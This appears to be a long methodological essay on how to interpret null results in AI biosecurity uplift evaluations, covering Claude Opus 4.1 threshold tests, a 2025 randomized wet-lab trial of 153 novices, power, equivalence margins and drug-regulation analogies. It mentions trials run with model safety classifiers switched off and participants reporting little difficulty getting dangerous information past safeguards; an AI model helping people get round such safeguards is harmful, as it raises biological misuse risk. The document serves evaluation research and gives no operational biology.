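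Some AI researchers have begun to combine these checks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which concerns changes in models' behaviour, adapts a method that uses known positive controls, a comparison of a model with itself that should find no difference, and equivalence limits set in advance.

### The tests of Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reports tests of Claude Opus 4.1, a modest update to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's rules did not require new tests for such a small change, but the company ran automated ones to confirm that the model was well below the thresholds for ASL-4, the level of protection above ASL-3. It concluded that the model was below those thresholds in every area tested.

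One test used 42 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The model solved 18.4 of them on average, or 44 percent, against a threshold of 50 percent. The interval depends on what the result is meant to show. The last two rows of the table use Miller's assumption that the model's chances of solving the problems are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. The number of attempts is also an assumption.

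| Claim | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Success rate on similar problems, from one attempt at each | 30% to 59% |
| Success rate on similar problems, from very many attempts at each | 35% to 53% |
| Success rate on these 42 problems only, from ten attempts at each | 40% to 48% |

The model's success rate on these particular problems was probably below 50 percent. But the capability in question covered a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours, and for that range the interval includes the threshold even with unlimited attempts.

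On an easier version of a robot-locomotion task, 1 of 30 attempts passed the threshold. The exact interval for the success rate is 0.1 to 17 percent. If the true rate is 1 in 30, someone who made 100 independent attempts and kept the best would pass the threshold 97 percent of the time. Describing the model as below the threshold is reasonable if the threshold applies to a typical attempt, but not if it applies to the best of many. Anthropic had no formal threshold for cybersecurity, and counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. Under that more cautious rule, a challenge that the model solves in 2.3 percent of attempts has an even chance of counting as solved. The model solved 18 of 35 challenges, compared with 16 for Opus 4.

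Anthropic gave the most weight to finding no significant differences between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 on the ASL-4 tests. On one of them, a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4.1 scored 0.48 ± 0.09 and Opus 4 scored 0.47 ± 0.09. If those margins are 95 percent half-widths, the difference could be anywhere from −0.12 to +0.14. Comparing the models question by question would probably have narrowed that range without more testing. Anthropic had better evidence from six short computational biology tasks, because Opus 4.1 scored below the level of concern on four of them, though not on the other two.

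### Official guidance on uncertainty

NIST published a draft guide to automated tests in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as preliminary and voluntary. NIST's February publication covers the statistics in more detail. It recommends that evaluators state which kind of accuracy they are estimating, and it demonstrates models that separate variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question.

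AISI researchers had proposed a related approach a year earlier. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian models that represent tasks, families of tasks and repeated attempts as separate levels. These models suit tests with few successes better than the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results. If every result is a failure, every resample contains only failures, and the bootstrap interval again runs from 0 to 0.

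NAAIMES's guidance of July 2026 asks evaluators to report standard errors or intervals and, where possible, to use a power analysis to choose the number of tasks. It does not cover how to interpret results, so it does not specify how low an upper bound must be to support a claim that a model lacks a capability.

NAAIMES also recommends that evaluators refine their instructions on one set of tasks and report results from another, typically 20 to 30 percent of the total, so that they don't tailor the instructions to the tasks they report. A test with 40 tasks would then have only 8 to 12 left for the final result, and if the model failed them all, the upper bound on its success rate would be between 22 and 31 percent. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tasks used for refinement usually matters more. Evaluators with few tasks can therefore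 keep more of them for the final test, but they risk missing a capability that better instructions would have brought out.

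## The 2025 laboratory trial of 153 novices and how its null result was read

Testing a model on its own leaves out the person who would act on its advice. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience tried to teach themselves practical biology, about half of them with AI. It was the largest trial of its kind, and it found no significant difference between the two groups in its main outcome. Some readers took this as proof that hands-on skill is a barrier AI cannot remove, while others thought the models of the time were too weak.

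### Eight weeks without a teacher

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial in detail. Most participants were undergraduates. Participants worked alone on five tasks in a laboratory, over up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received only safety training and had to work out which methods and materials to use.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had the same four-hour lesson in using AI before learning which group they were in. The researchers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, for the internet-only group. Four people in that group later reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them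 did not change any conclusion.

Participants knew whether they had AI, but the scientists who judged their work didn't know which participants had it, because two coordinators collected the samples and mixed the groups together. The statisticians also wrote their analysis code before they learned who was in which group.

The main outcome was success at all three "core" tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Five of the 76 people without AI (6.6 percent) completed all three, compared with 4 of the 77 with AI (5.2 percent). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

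The p-value is 0.759. It comes from a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which looks only for a benefit from AI.

Dropouts do not explain the result. The main analysis counts the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. The per-protocol analysis excludes them; in it, 5 of 64 people succeeded without AI and 4 of 64 with it, and the interval for the ratio is almost the same as in the main analysis.

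### How 90 percent power became 36

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, assuming that 18.8 percent of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4 percent with it. With about 75 people per group, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level has 90 percent power to detect a gap that large.

| Task | Planned success, without and with AI | Actual success, without and with AI |
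|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% and 58% | 55% and 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% and 85.5% | 18% and 16% |
| Producing a virus | 42% and 63% | 12% and 18% |
| All three | 18.8% and 40.4% | 6.6% and 5.2% |

The control group grew cells about as well as planned but did far worse than planned at the other two tasks. Because the main outcome required all three, few people in either group could achieve it.

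When successes are this rare, chance can easily hide a large relative effect. If AI doubled the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the success rate would rise from 6.6 percent to 12.4 percent, or between 9 and 10 people in the AI group. But with 5 successes in the control group, the AI group needed 13 for a significant result.

Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73 percent power to detect a tripling. The first figure is probably too high, because an exact calculation for the test the trial used, Fisher's exact test, gives about 24 percent. With either figure, the trial would probably have missed a doubling. These calculations use the base rate from the trial but not the effect it found, so Hoenig and Heisey's objection to "observed power" does not apply.

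### The same result against several margins

The trial tested for superiority, so Hong and colleagues did not set a margin within which a difference would count as unimportant. A drug company could not choose that margin after seeing the results, but trying several here shows which claims the data could have supported. The interval for the risk difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points.

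| Margin | Origin of the figure | Upper end of the 95% interval | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 5 | Anthropic's 2025 level of "significant additional risk" | 2.62 | Yes |
| Ratio of 2.8 | Anthropic's 2025 limit for acceptable risk | 2.62 | Yes, narrowly |
| Ratio of 2 | A doubling | 2.62 | No |
| Ratio of 1.5 | An increase of half | 2.62 | No |
| 15 points | The gain implied by the median forecasts | 6.9 | Yes |
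| 10 points | A rise from 6.6 to 16.6 percent | 6.9 | Yes |
| 5 points | The margin in the imaginary study of 150 people | 6.9 | No |

Anthropic set its limits for scores on written plans, so they serve here only as a comparison. The conclusion about the 2.8 limit is also fragile. Hong and colleagues calculated the confidence interval for the ratio with Koopman's method, which suits small counts. A simpler method based on logarithms gives an upper end of 2.83, just above the limit. If one more person in the AI group had succeeded, even Koopman's method would have given about 3.1.

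The interval for the difference depends less on the method. A simple normal approximation gives −8.8 to +6.1 percentage points, and the method Hong and colleagues used gives −9.9 to +6.9. Both intervals exclude a gain of 15 points but include a gain of 5.

It matters more whether the margin is a ratio or a difference. Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians:

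| Forecasters | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The trial's interval rules out every forecast difference in the table but none of the forecast ratios, so a writer could argue that the trial refuted the forecasters, or that it didn't, by choosing which measure to report.

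The two scales disagree because the control group's true success rate is uncertain. With 5 successes in 76, it could be from about 3 to 14 percent. A ratio of 2.62 fits the data best if the true rates are about 3.2 percent without AI and 8.4 percent with it, a difference of only 5 points. The trial therefore shows that AI did not enable a large share of these novices to complete the core tasks, but it doesn't rule out that AI multiplied a small chance of success.

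The ratio of success rates is probably the better scale for judging misuse. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, so a real attacker working alone would presumably succeed less often, and a difference in percentage points would not carry over. The FDA preferred ratios for heart attack drugs for a similar reason. But the trial provides the least evidence on this scale. Using the base rate that best fits the data under each hypothesis, the results are only about 2.6 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the success rate. The equivalent figure was more than 100 in about half of the non-significant drug trials from 2021 described earlier.

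### Signs of a smaller benefit

The task of growing cells gave clearer information, because more than half of the participants succeeded.

| People included | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone randomized | 42 of 76 | 53 of 77 | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
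| Per-protocol set | 40 of 64 | 51 of 64 | 17.2 (1.5 to 31.8) | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) | 0.025 |

Only one of the two analyses is significant, but they agree closely. Both suggest that AI helped, and both leave the size of the benefit very uncertain. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four individual tasks because, they argued, each reflects a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the threshold to 0.0125, which neither result would have met. However, there is also evidence of a benefit in how quickly people succeeded at this task. Those with AI did so about six days earlier on average, with an interval from one to eleven days.

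The result for the cell-growing task also reverses the pattern of the main outcome. The ratio interval rules out a doubling, while the difference interval includes a gain of 15 percentage points and even 25. A doubling was impossible because 55 percent of the control group succeeded, and twice that exceeds 100 percent. A ratio margin of 2 would therefore be meaningless for this task, although it is demanding for the three tasks together.

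Hong and colleagues also recorded how far each person got. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps across four tasks, falling behind only at the final step of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones, so a few capable people could put their group ahead at many steps. A statistical model that treats each task's steps as a sequence avoids this double counting within a task, and it puts the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. This is decent evidence of some benefit, but progress matters for misuse only if people eventually finish.

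Because the results were sparse, Hong and colleagues fitted one Bayesian model to all five tasks. It allows for differences in people's skill and uses the results from each task to help estimate the others. For a "typical" new task of the same kind, the estimate is that AI multiplies success by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

That interval happens to have the same upper end as the interval for the main outcome, 0.24 to 2.62. The main outcome's interval is a confidence interval for completing all three core tasks, based on nine successes. The interval for the single hypothetical task is a Bayesian credible interval, which should contain the true value with 95 percent probability if the model and its prior are right.

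A gain on one task doesn't measure the gain on the whole sequence. If AI multiplied success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by almost 2.9. The tasks in this trial were far from independent, since participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce a virus. The model's estimate for the three core tasks is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

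Active Site's summary for general readers gives the range of 0.69 to 2.4 right after the completion rates of 5 and 7 percent. Readers could easily mistake it for the interval around those rates, which is much wider. The narrower range also depends on a model the researchers chose after seeing the data. It is a reasonable best guess about the size of the effect, but a regulator would not accept it as proof that the effect is below a limit.

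### Should the result have lowered estimates of risk?

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues in a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the result was very informative. It surprised most experts, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk. It also gave researchers a baseline for what novices can do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

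Forecasters changed their risk estimates only slightly after learning the trial's results. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked them for the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. When 65 of them answered again, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly, but by their own count only 26 of the 65 did, while 30 made no change and nine raised their estimates.

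Whether someone should have lowered their estimate depends on what they had expected. Anyone who thought AI would raise novices' success rate from 12 to 27 percent had good reason to lower it, because the results are very hard to reconcile with those rates. Someone who expected AI to double a success rate of 4 percent had little reason to. Righetti is right that the trial should have lowered many experts' estimates, since most of them expected far more success than it found, but this doesn't mean that the remaining risk is small.

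Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory work. That conclusion is fair if "substantially" means 15 percentage points, but not if it means a doubling. Active Site is more careful in its summary, saying that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result and that the data give some confidence that there was no large effect.

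### Whether the trial tested the right people

Some critics think trials should study experts instead. People who already know some biology can ask better questions and notice wrong answers, so they will probably benefit from a new model before novices do. If companies add safeguards only after novices succeed, more capable attackers may already have had years of help. Past attackers also had training. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had scientific degrees, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

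The argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a huge scale, a country of 300 million would have 300 such people, but a group of 200,000 biologists would probably have none. A small increase in novices' abilities might therefore matter more than a large increase in experts'. Both arguments seem sound, so researchers need evidence about both groups. A null result for novices is weak evidence about experts, because nearly everyone in the trial lacked the knowledge that helps people use AI well. Righetti agrees that the trial directly tested only one kind of threat, and expects trials with experts to be much harder to run.

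The novices may also have used AI poorly. About 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. A determined attacker might spend months learning to use a model better. Righetti sees this as a reason trials might underestimate what AI can do in the real world.

Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and they take this as an argument against a simple link between use and success. But the estimated odds ratio is 1.39 for each standard deviation of extra use, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. The data fit a strong link about as well as they fit no link, so this is another null result from too few people. Heavy users may also have been those who were struggling, which would hide a real benefit.

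### Large gains on a computer

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found that models from the same period helped novices a great deal, though on computer tasks rather than laboratory work. Participants were given difficult biology questions and design problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet on seven of the eight sets. On three of the four sets that experts also answered, novices with AI beat the experts, who had only the internet.

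Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, about three and a half times as high. If accuracy without AI was exactly 5 percent, the interval corresponds to 12 to 27 percent accuracy with AI, so even the lower end is more than double.

The base rate was about as low as in the laboratory trial, so a low rate alone does not make a study uninformative. Zhang and colleagues could measure the effect more precisely because the gain was larger and most people answered many questions. The people who answered the written and multiple-choice questions also alternated between working with and without AI, so each served partly as their own comparison. However, there were only ten of them. Their many answers can show clearly that AI helped those ten, but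 are weaker evidence about novices in general. Another 47 people worked on the coding problems, usually one each.

AI did not help on one set, a long design problem in virology, where people scored 0.58 without it and 0.53 with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI lost much of its advantage because they had given everyone the key research paper, so participants didn't need AI to find it. They also left out part of the instructions by accident, and models sometimes refused to answer. Someone who saw only this result could have concluded that AI was no help with virology, although it helped a lot on other virology questions.

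The study has a weak null finding of its own. Its abstract states that 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting dangerous information despite the models' safeguards, but according to the results, these participants simply gave no indication of difficulty. Some may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

The two studies are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measured whether people could find the right answer, while the laboratory trial measured whether people could carry out the work. Many readers concluded that the novices lacked hands-on skill and that AI could not teach it through text.

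### Wrong advice that newer models no longer give

In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND challenged that conclusion in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026). They re-examined the trial's AI conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task. Before doing any work by hand in that task, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

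In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had chosen correctly, yet only 12 completed the task. That suggested a success rate of 21 percent for the practical work, and so a serious barrier of hands-on skill. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. The notebooks told a different story about what people used in their final attempt:

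- 27 people used the wrong materials.
- 4 people used the right materials with the wrong method.
- 29 people used the right materials and method, and 12 of them succeeded.

Among people who had a chance of succeeding, the rate was 41 percent, with an interval from about 26 to 59 percent. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice. They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better.

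If all 60 people had used the right materials and method and then done as well as those 29, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32 percent) would have completed the task. The control group's rate was 18 percent. The 32 percent estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly despite poor advice may also have been better at practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues say that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway, and give 41 percent as the highest possible success rate.

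The reanalysis explains many of the failures, but it is not a new measurement of uplift. Its counts cover only the AI group, so they can't show how often people without AI made the same mistakes. The comparison with newer models tests their advice, not what novices do with it. Still, the reanalysis weakens the argument that the need for hands-on skill will keep protecting us as models improve, because many participants in 2025 failed before that skill mattered, at a step where better advice could have helped them.

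A null result about AI goes out of date quickly because companies keep releasing new models. A finding that a drug does not cause heart attacks, by contrast, remains true as long as the drug stays the same. The trial ended in August 2025, and companies had released newer models by the time its results appeared in February 2026. Righetti counts four leading models that came out while the trial was running. Participants could use two models from August 2025, but one of them became available only four days before the trial ended.

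Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, measured how quickly results of this kind go out of date. They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By September 2026, 44 percent of the findings had expired, meaning that at most a fifth of the original effect remained. Another 34 percent had weakened, 16 percent had persisted and 6 percent had strengthened. Most of the expired findings were about things models could not do, such as count letters or avoid inventing references.

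These findings were about models, not people, and widely cited findings may not be typical. But "AI does not help novices" depends partly on what AI can't do, and findings of that kind went out of date most often. A finding that AI does help should stay true for longer, because newer models will usually be at least as useful unless companies add safeguards.

After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters predicted that the share of people with AI who completed the core tasks would rise only from 5.2 percent to 7 percent if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and to 11 percent in 2030. They had overestimated AI the first time and may have corrected too far, since they answered before the reanalysis showed how many failures began with the wrong choice of materials or method. A trial of the same size could hardly test their 2026 forecast, because the predicted rise is about one extra success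 among 77 people.

Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quick tests of each new model in between. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, though Righetti expects later ones to be faster. The proposal assumes a company can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. It does not work for models that anyone can download, because the company cannot take back copies that people downloaded before a trial showed the model was dangerous.

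## What drug and toxicology rules would require of an AI null result

If a drug company submitted a study like the 2025 laboratory trial as evidence of safety, regulators would reject it. The researchers had not set a margin, and they had chosen a sample that could detect only a large benefit. They had no positive control to show that the trial could have detected a smaller one, and newer models were already replacing those they tested. A future trial could fix each of these problems, at a cost that depends mostly on the margin.

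### How many people a margin requires

Suppose 6.6 percent of people succeed without AI, as in the 2025 trial, and AI truly makes no difference. Researchers want a 90 percent chance of showing that any gain is below the margin, with a one-sided alpha of 0.05. For a margin m on the risk difference and a base rate p, the number of people per group is approximately

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.28)² / m².

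With p = 0.066 and m = 0.05, this gives 422. For a margin R on the risk ratio, the formula is

n = 2 × (1 − p)/p × (1.645 + 1.28)² / (ln R)².

The last column of the table uses the 2025 trial's cost of about $12,400 per participant, which would probably fall in a larger trial.

| Margin | Success rate with AI at the margin | People per group | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 11.6% | 420 | $10 million |
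| 2 points | 8.6% | 2,640 | $66 million |
| Ratio of 2 | 13.2% | 500 | $13 million |
| Ratio of 1.5 | 9.9% | 1,470 | $37 million |

A more exact formula adds 1 to 6 percent to these sample sizes, and the alpha of 0.025 that drug regulators use would add 23 percent. The 5-point margin is stricter than a doubling but requires fewer people, because a ratio depends more heavily on the control group's success rate, which is uncertain.

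Few uplift studies have been close to this size. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run randomized trials of this kind or similar studies. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. If a study of 110 people has two equal groups and a base rate of 6.6 percent, and the AI system gives no help, the study has a 90 percent chance of ruling out a gain of 14 percentage points or, when the effect is measured as a ratio, a ratio of roughly 8.

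The numbers in the table also assume that AI has no effect. If AI actually raises success by 2 points, researchers need about 1,330 people per group, instead of 420, to show the gain is below 5 points. A developer who suspects its model helps a little therefore has to run a much larger trial or argue for a wider margin.

A wrong guess about the base rate can also leave a trial with too little power. The 2025 trial's designers expected 18.8 percent of the control group to succeed. At that rate, about 154 people per group would be enough to rule out a doubling with 90 percent power. At the actual rate of 6.6 percent, a trial of that size would have had 49 percent power. Makers of diabetes drugs dealt with this problem by planning for a number of heart attacks and strokes instead of a number of patients. An AI trial that has to rule out a doubling could likewise recruit until about 67 people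 in total had succeeded, compared with nine in the 2025 trial.

### Scores instead of passes

Researchers can use far fewer people if they measure how well each person did, not just whether they finished. In a trial where 93 percent of people fail, a pass-or-fail outcome treats someone who gave up on the first day the same as someone who made one mistake at the end.

Suppose participants' scores follow a normal distribution and the top 6.6 percent of the control group count as successes. If AI raises everyone's score by the same amount, a rise of 0.39 standard deviations would double the success rate. Ruling out a rise of d standard deviations requires 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)²/d² people per group.

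| Margin | Equivalent rise in score (standard deviations) | People per group, scores | People per group, pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.31 | 180 | 420 |
| 2 points | 0.14 | 870 | 2,640 |
| Ratio of 2 | 0.39 | 110 | 500 |
| Ratio of 1.5 | 0.22 | 360 | 1,470 |

A skills test before the trial would reduce the required sample size further. If the test correlates at 0.6 with the final score, adjusting for it cuts the sample by 36 percent, so ruling out a doubling would take about 70 people per group, which is close to the size of the 2025 trial.

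METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with an outcome of this kind. Participants all had the same task of speeding up a script that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

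If the time people need for such a task typically varies by a factor of about 1.65 (a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale), a trial could rule out a 1.5-fold speed-up with only 26 people per group. But a 1.5-fold speed-up is not the same as a 50 percent higher chance of success, and a regulator would want to know how faster work would affect misuse.

The same difficulty applies to scores. In the 2025 trial, people with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 steps, yet slightly fewer of them completed the core tasks. An average score overstates the added risk if AI helps most with the early steps, and understates it if AI helps only the few people who are close to succeeding. Researchers who use scores should therefore set the margin on the score and give evidence of how scores relate to completing the task.

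### Showing that the trial could have found uplift

The rule for heart rhythm studies originally required a positive control with an effect near the size that worries regulators. In an AI trial, the positive control could be a third group with a human coach. If coaching raised success from 6.6 to 25 percent, comparing about 50 coached people with a control group of 500 would give a 90 percent chance of a significant result. That result would show only that the trial could detect a near-quadrupling of success. For a trial meant to rule out a doubling, a better positive control would be a form of help that only doubles success, but the third group would then need about 300 people.

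Without such a group, an unsuitable task can produce a reassuring result. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends tasks that few or no people can complete without AI, to leave room for improvement, which makes sense when researchers are looking for uplift. But if the task is so hard that nobody in either group completes it, 60 people with AI are enough to put the upper bound on their success rate at 4.9 percent. The trial would then meet a 5-point margin even if AI had helped everyone with every step except the last.

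Control groups without AI are becoming hard to recruit, which also threatens sensitivity. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced software developers by 20 percent in early 2025, and began a larger experiment that August. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They think this probably makes the estimated speed-up too low, presumably because the people who gain most from AI stay away. In a study of misuse, the same bias would make a model look safer than it is.

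People in an internet-only group may use chatbots anyway. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested lending participants restricted laptops, or offering an amnesty after the study so that people who had used AI would admit it. As in a drug trial, a regulator would probably want to see both an analysis of everyone randomized and one that excludes people who broke the rules.

METR's pilot avoided the recruitment problem by giving everyone AI. In this design, the older model is the comparator, like the existing drug in a non-inferiority trial. Showing that the new model adds little beyond the older one does not measure what either adds compared with working without AI. To estimate that, researchers need earlier trials of the older model against a control group without AI, and they have to assume that the older model's effect has not changed since. The FDA makes the same assumption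 about old drugs, but it is riskier here because people keep getting better at using AI.

### A named model, a named population and an expiry date

Regulators approve a particular drug for particular patients, but an AI model can change during a study. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing many more requests after an update, and that the research team had lost access to the earlier version. If such an update reaches everyone at the same time, the comparison between the groups is still fair, but the result describes a changing product. If it reaches some participants earlier than others, the comparison suffers too. Paskov and colleagues report proposals for developers to guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study, and a claim about a named model requires at least that guarantee.

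The claim must also specify which route to harm the researchers tested. Misuse studies can cover only a few of the routes an attacker might take, and an interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. If a developer ran separate trials of four routes, each with 90 percent power, and the results were independent, a harmless model would pass all four only 66 percent of the time. Raising that to 90 percent would require about 97 percent power in each trial.

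A claim of no added risk can stop being true even if the model never changes. Interviewees pointed out that people get better at using AI, so the same group might do better with the same model six months later. They thought studies often confuse how much a model helps people today with how much it would help them a few years after its release. The later effect usually matters more for a safety decision, particularly if anyone can download and keep the model.

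Drug regulation offers a way to avoid repeating the trial for every new model. A generic drug does not need its own trial in thousands of patients, because its maker can show that it produces the same blood levels as the original. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* proposes a similar approach, in which researchers would run one or more large trials, identify exactly where AI helps people, and turn those points into automated tests for later models. A developer could then renew its claim of no added risk by showing that a new model scores no higher than the model in the trial.

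This would work only if the automated scores predict how much people benefit. Decades of evidence support using blood levels this way, but researchers would have to check the AI tests against further trials from time to time. Developers would also have to keep comparing new models with the one used in the trial, because comparing each model only with its predecessor allows small differences to add up, a problem known as biocreep.

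### What emerging standards ask for

No AI standard yet sets a margin, but some would make a missing margin easier to notice. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a developer should report which results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. The developer should also report what conditions would make its conclusions false and whether those conditions were registered beforehand. A developer could hardly do this for an uplift trial without naming a margin.

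Under STREAM, developers should also report how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them. If details are too sensitive to publish, an independent body can examine them and vouch for the report. But STREAM was written mainly for automated tests of models and gives only preliminary guidance on trials with people. It also covers the quality of the reporting, not of the study, so a developer could comply fully with a margin so wide that any model would pass.

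*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* applies directly to uplift trials. It contains 33 guidelines and ties the strength of a claim to how far outsiders can check it. At the lowest level, researchers disclose what they did. At higher levels, they share their data and code, then have an independent party verify both, and finally have others repeat the analysis or the study. This would matter for null results because some uplift studies are never published. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies, three of which researchers did not expect to publish for reasons of security or commercial confidentiality, so outsiders cannot tell what those three found.

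The most debatable guideline is the alpha of 0.005 for novel claims about AI's effects, a tenth of the usual level. In a study with 80 percent power at the two-sided 0.05 level, the true effect lies 2.80 standard errors from zero. At 0.005, an estimate must be 2.81 standard errors from zero to be significant, so the same study has a 50 percent chance of detecting that effect. Restoring 80 percent power takes about 70 percent more participants. A research team that adopts the stricter level without enlarging its study makes fewer false claims of uplift but misses real uplift more than twice as often.

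That trade-off suits a company's announcement that its product makes workers more productive, but not a study of whether a model helps people cause mass casualties. The guidelines do reduce the problem by replacing the labels "significant" and "non-significant" with "suggestive", "strong" and "very strong" evidence. A p-value of 0.02 for uplift would then be reported as evidence of some strength, so readers would be less likely to mistake it for a finding of no effect.

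The dispute largely disappears if researchers reverse the null hypothesis, as the EPA did for waste water. Alpha then becomes the chance of clearing a model whose uplift is exactly at the margin, so a stricter alpha makes false reassurance less likely. With an alpha of 0.005, ruling out a 5-point gain would take about 730 people per group instead of 420. Researchers cannot decide from the statistics alone whether the extra certainty is worth the money, because that is a question of inductive risk.

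### Margins chosen after the results

Most published uplift studies had no margin. Adding one afterwards is tempting because the data already exist and another trial would cost millions.

Campbell and Gustafson (2020), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, argue that a margin can be set after the data are collected, as long as it is independent of them. In their extreme example, a researcher sees a 90 percent interval of −0.2 to 0.5, sets the margin at 0.51 in either direction, and declares the treatments equivalent. A researcher who did this every time would find equivalence in every study, even when the treatments differed greatly.

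Fixing the margin before a trial ensures that it is independent of the results, but does not make it sensible. The makers of ximelagatran chose a margin of 2 percentage points before their trials began, and the trials met it. FDA advisers later judged that margin too generous, and the agency, which was also worried about liver damage, refused to approve the drug. The company testing Afrezza, an inhaled insulin, set no non-inferiority margin, so the FDA applied its standard margin for insulins, 0.4 percentage points on a measure of long-term blood sugar. The upper end of the confidence interval was 0.3, and the agency accepted that the drug was non-inferior. It could do so because the standard existed before the trial and so had not been chosen to fit the results.

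European regulators have said that a company may claim a narrower margin than it planned if the confidence interval fits inside the narrower margin, but may never claim a wider one. Campbell and Gustafson point out that a company could exploit this by starting with the widest possible margin and shrinking it until it just contains that interval. The error rate would stay at its stated level, but a second trial of the same size would have only about a 50 percent chance of meeting the margin the company claimed from the first.

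AI has no standard margin like the one for insulin. Anthropic published its ratio of 2.8 in May 2025, before the 2025 laboratory trial began, so in one sense that margin is independent of the trial's results. But Anthropic meant it for scores on written plans. If an analyst picks it from several possible margins after seeing that the interval for the trial's ratio ends at 2.62, the choice is no longer independent of the results.

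Even after the margin is set, an analyst can choose the interval. With the usual 95 percent interval, the 2025 trial does not rule out a gain of 5 points. A one-sided alpha of 0.05 corresponds to a 90 percent interval. The upper end of that interval is 4.9 points under the simplest formula, so the trial passes, but 5.4 points under the method used in the trial, so it fails. A protocol should therefore specify the interval and the formula as well as the margin.

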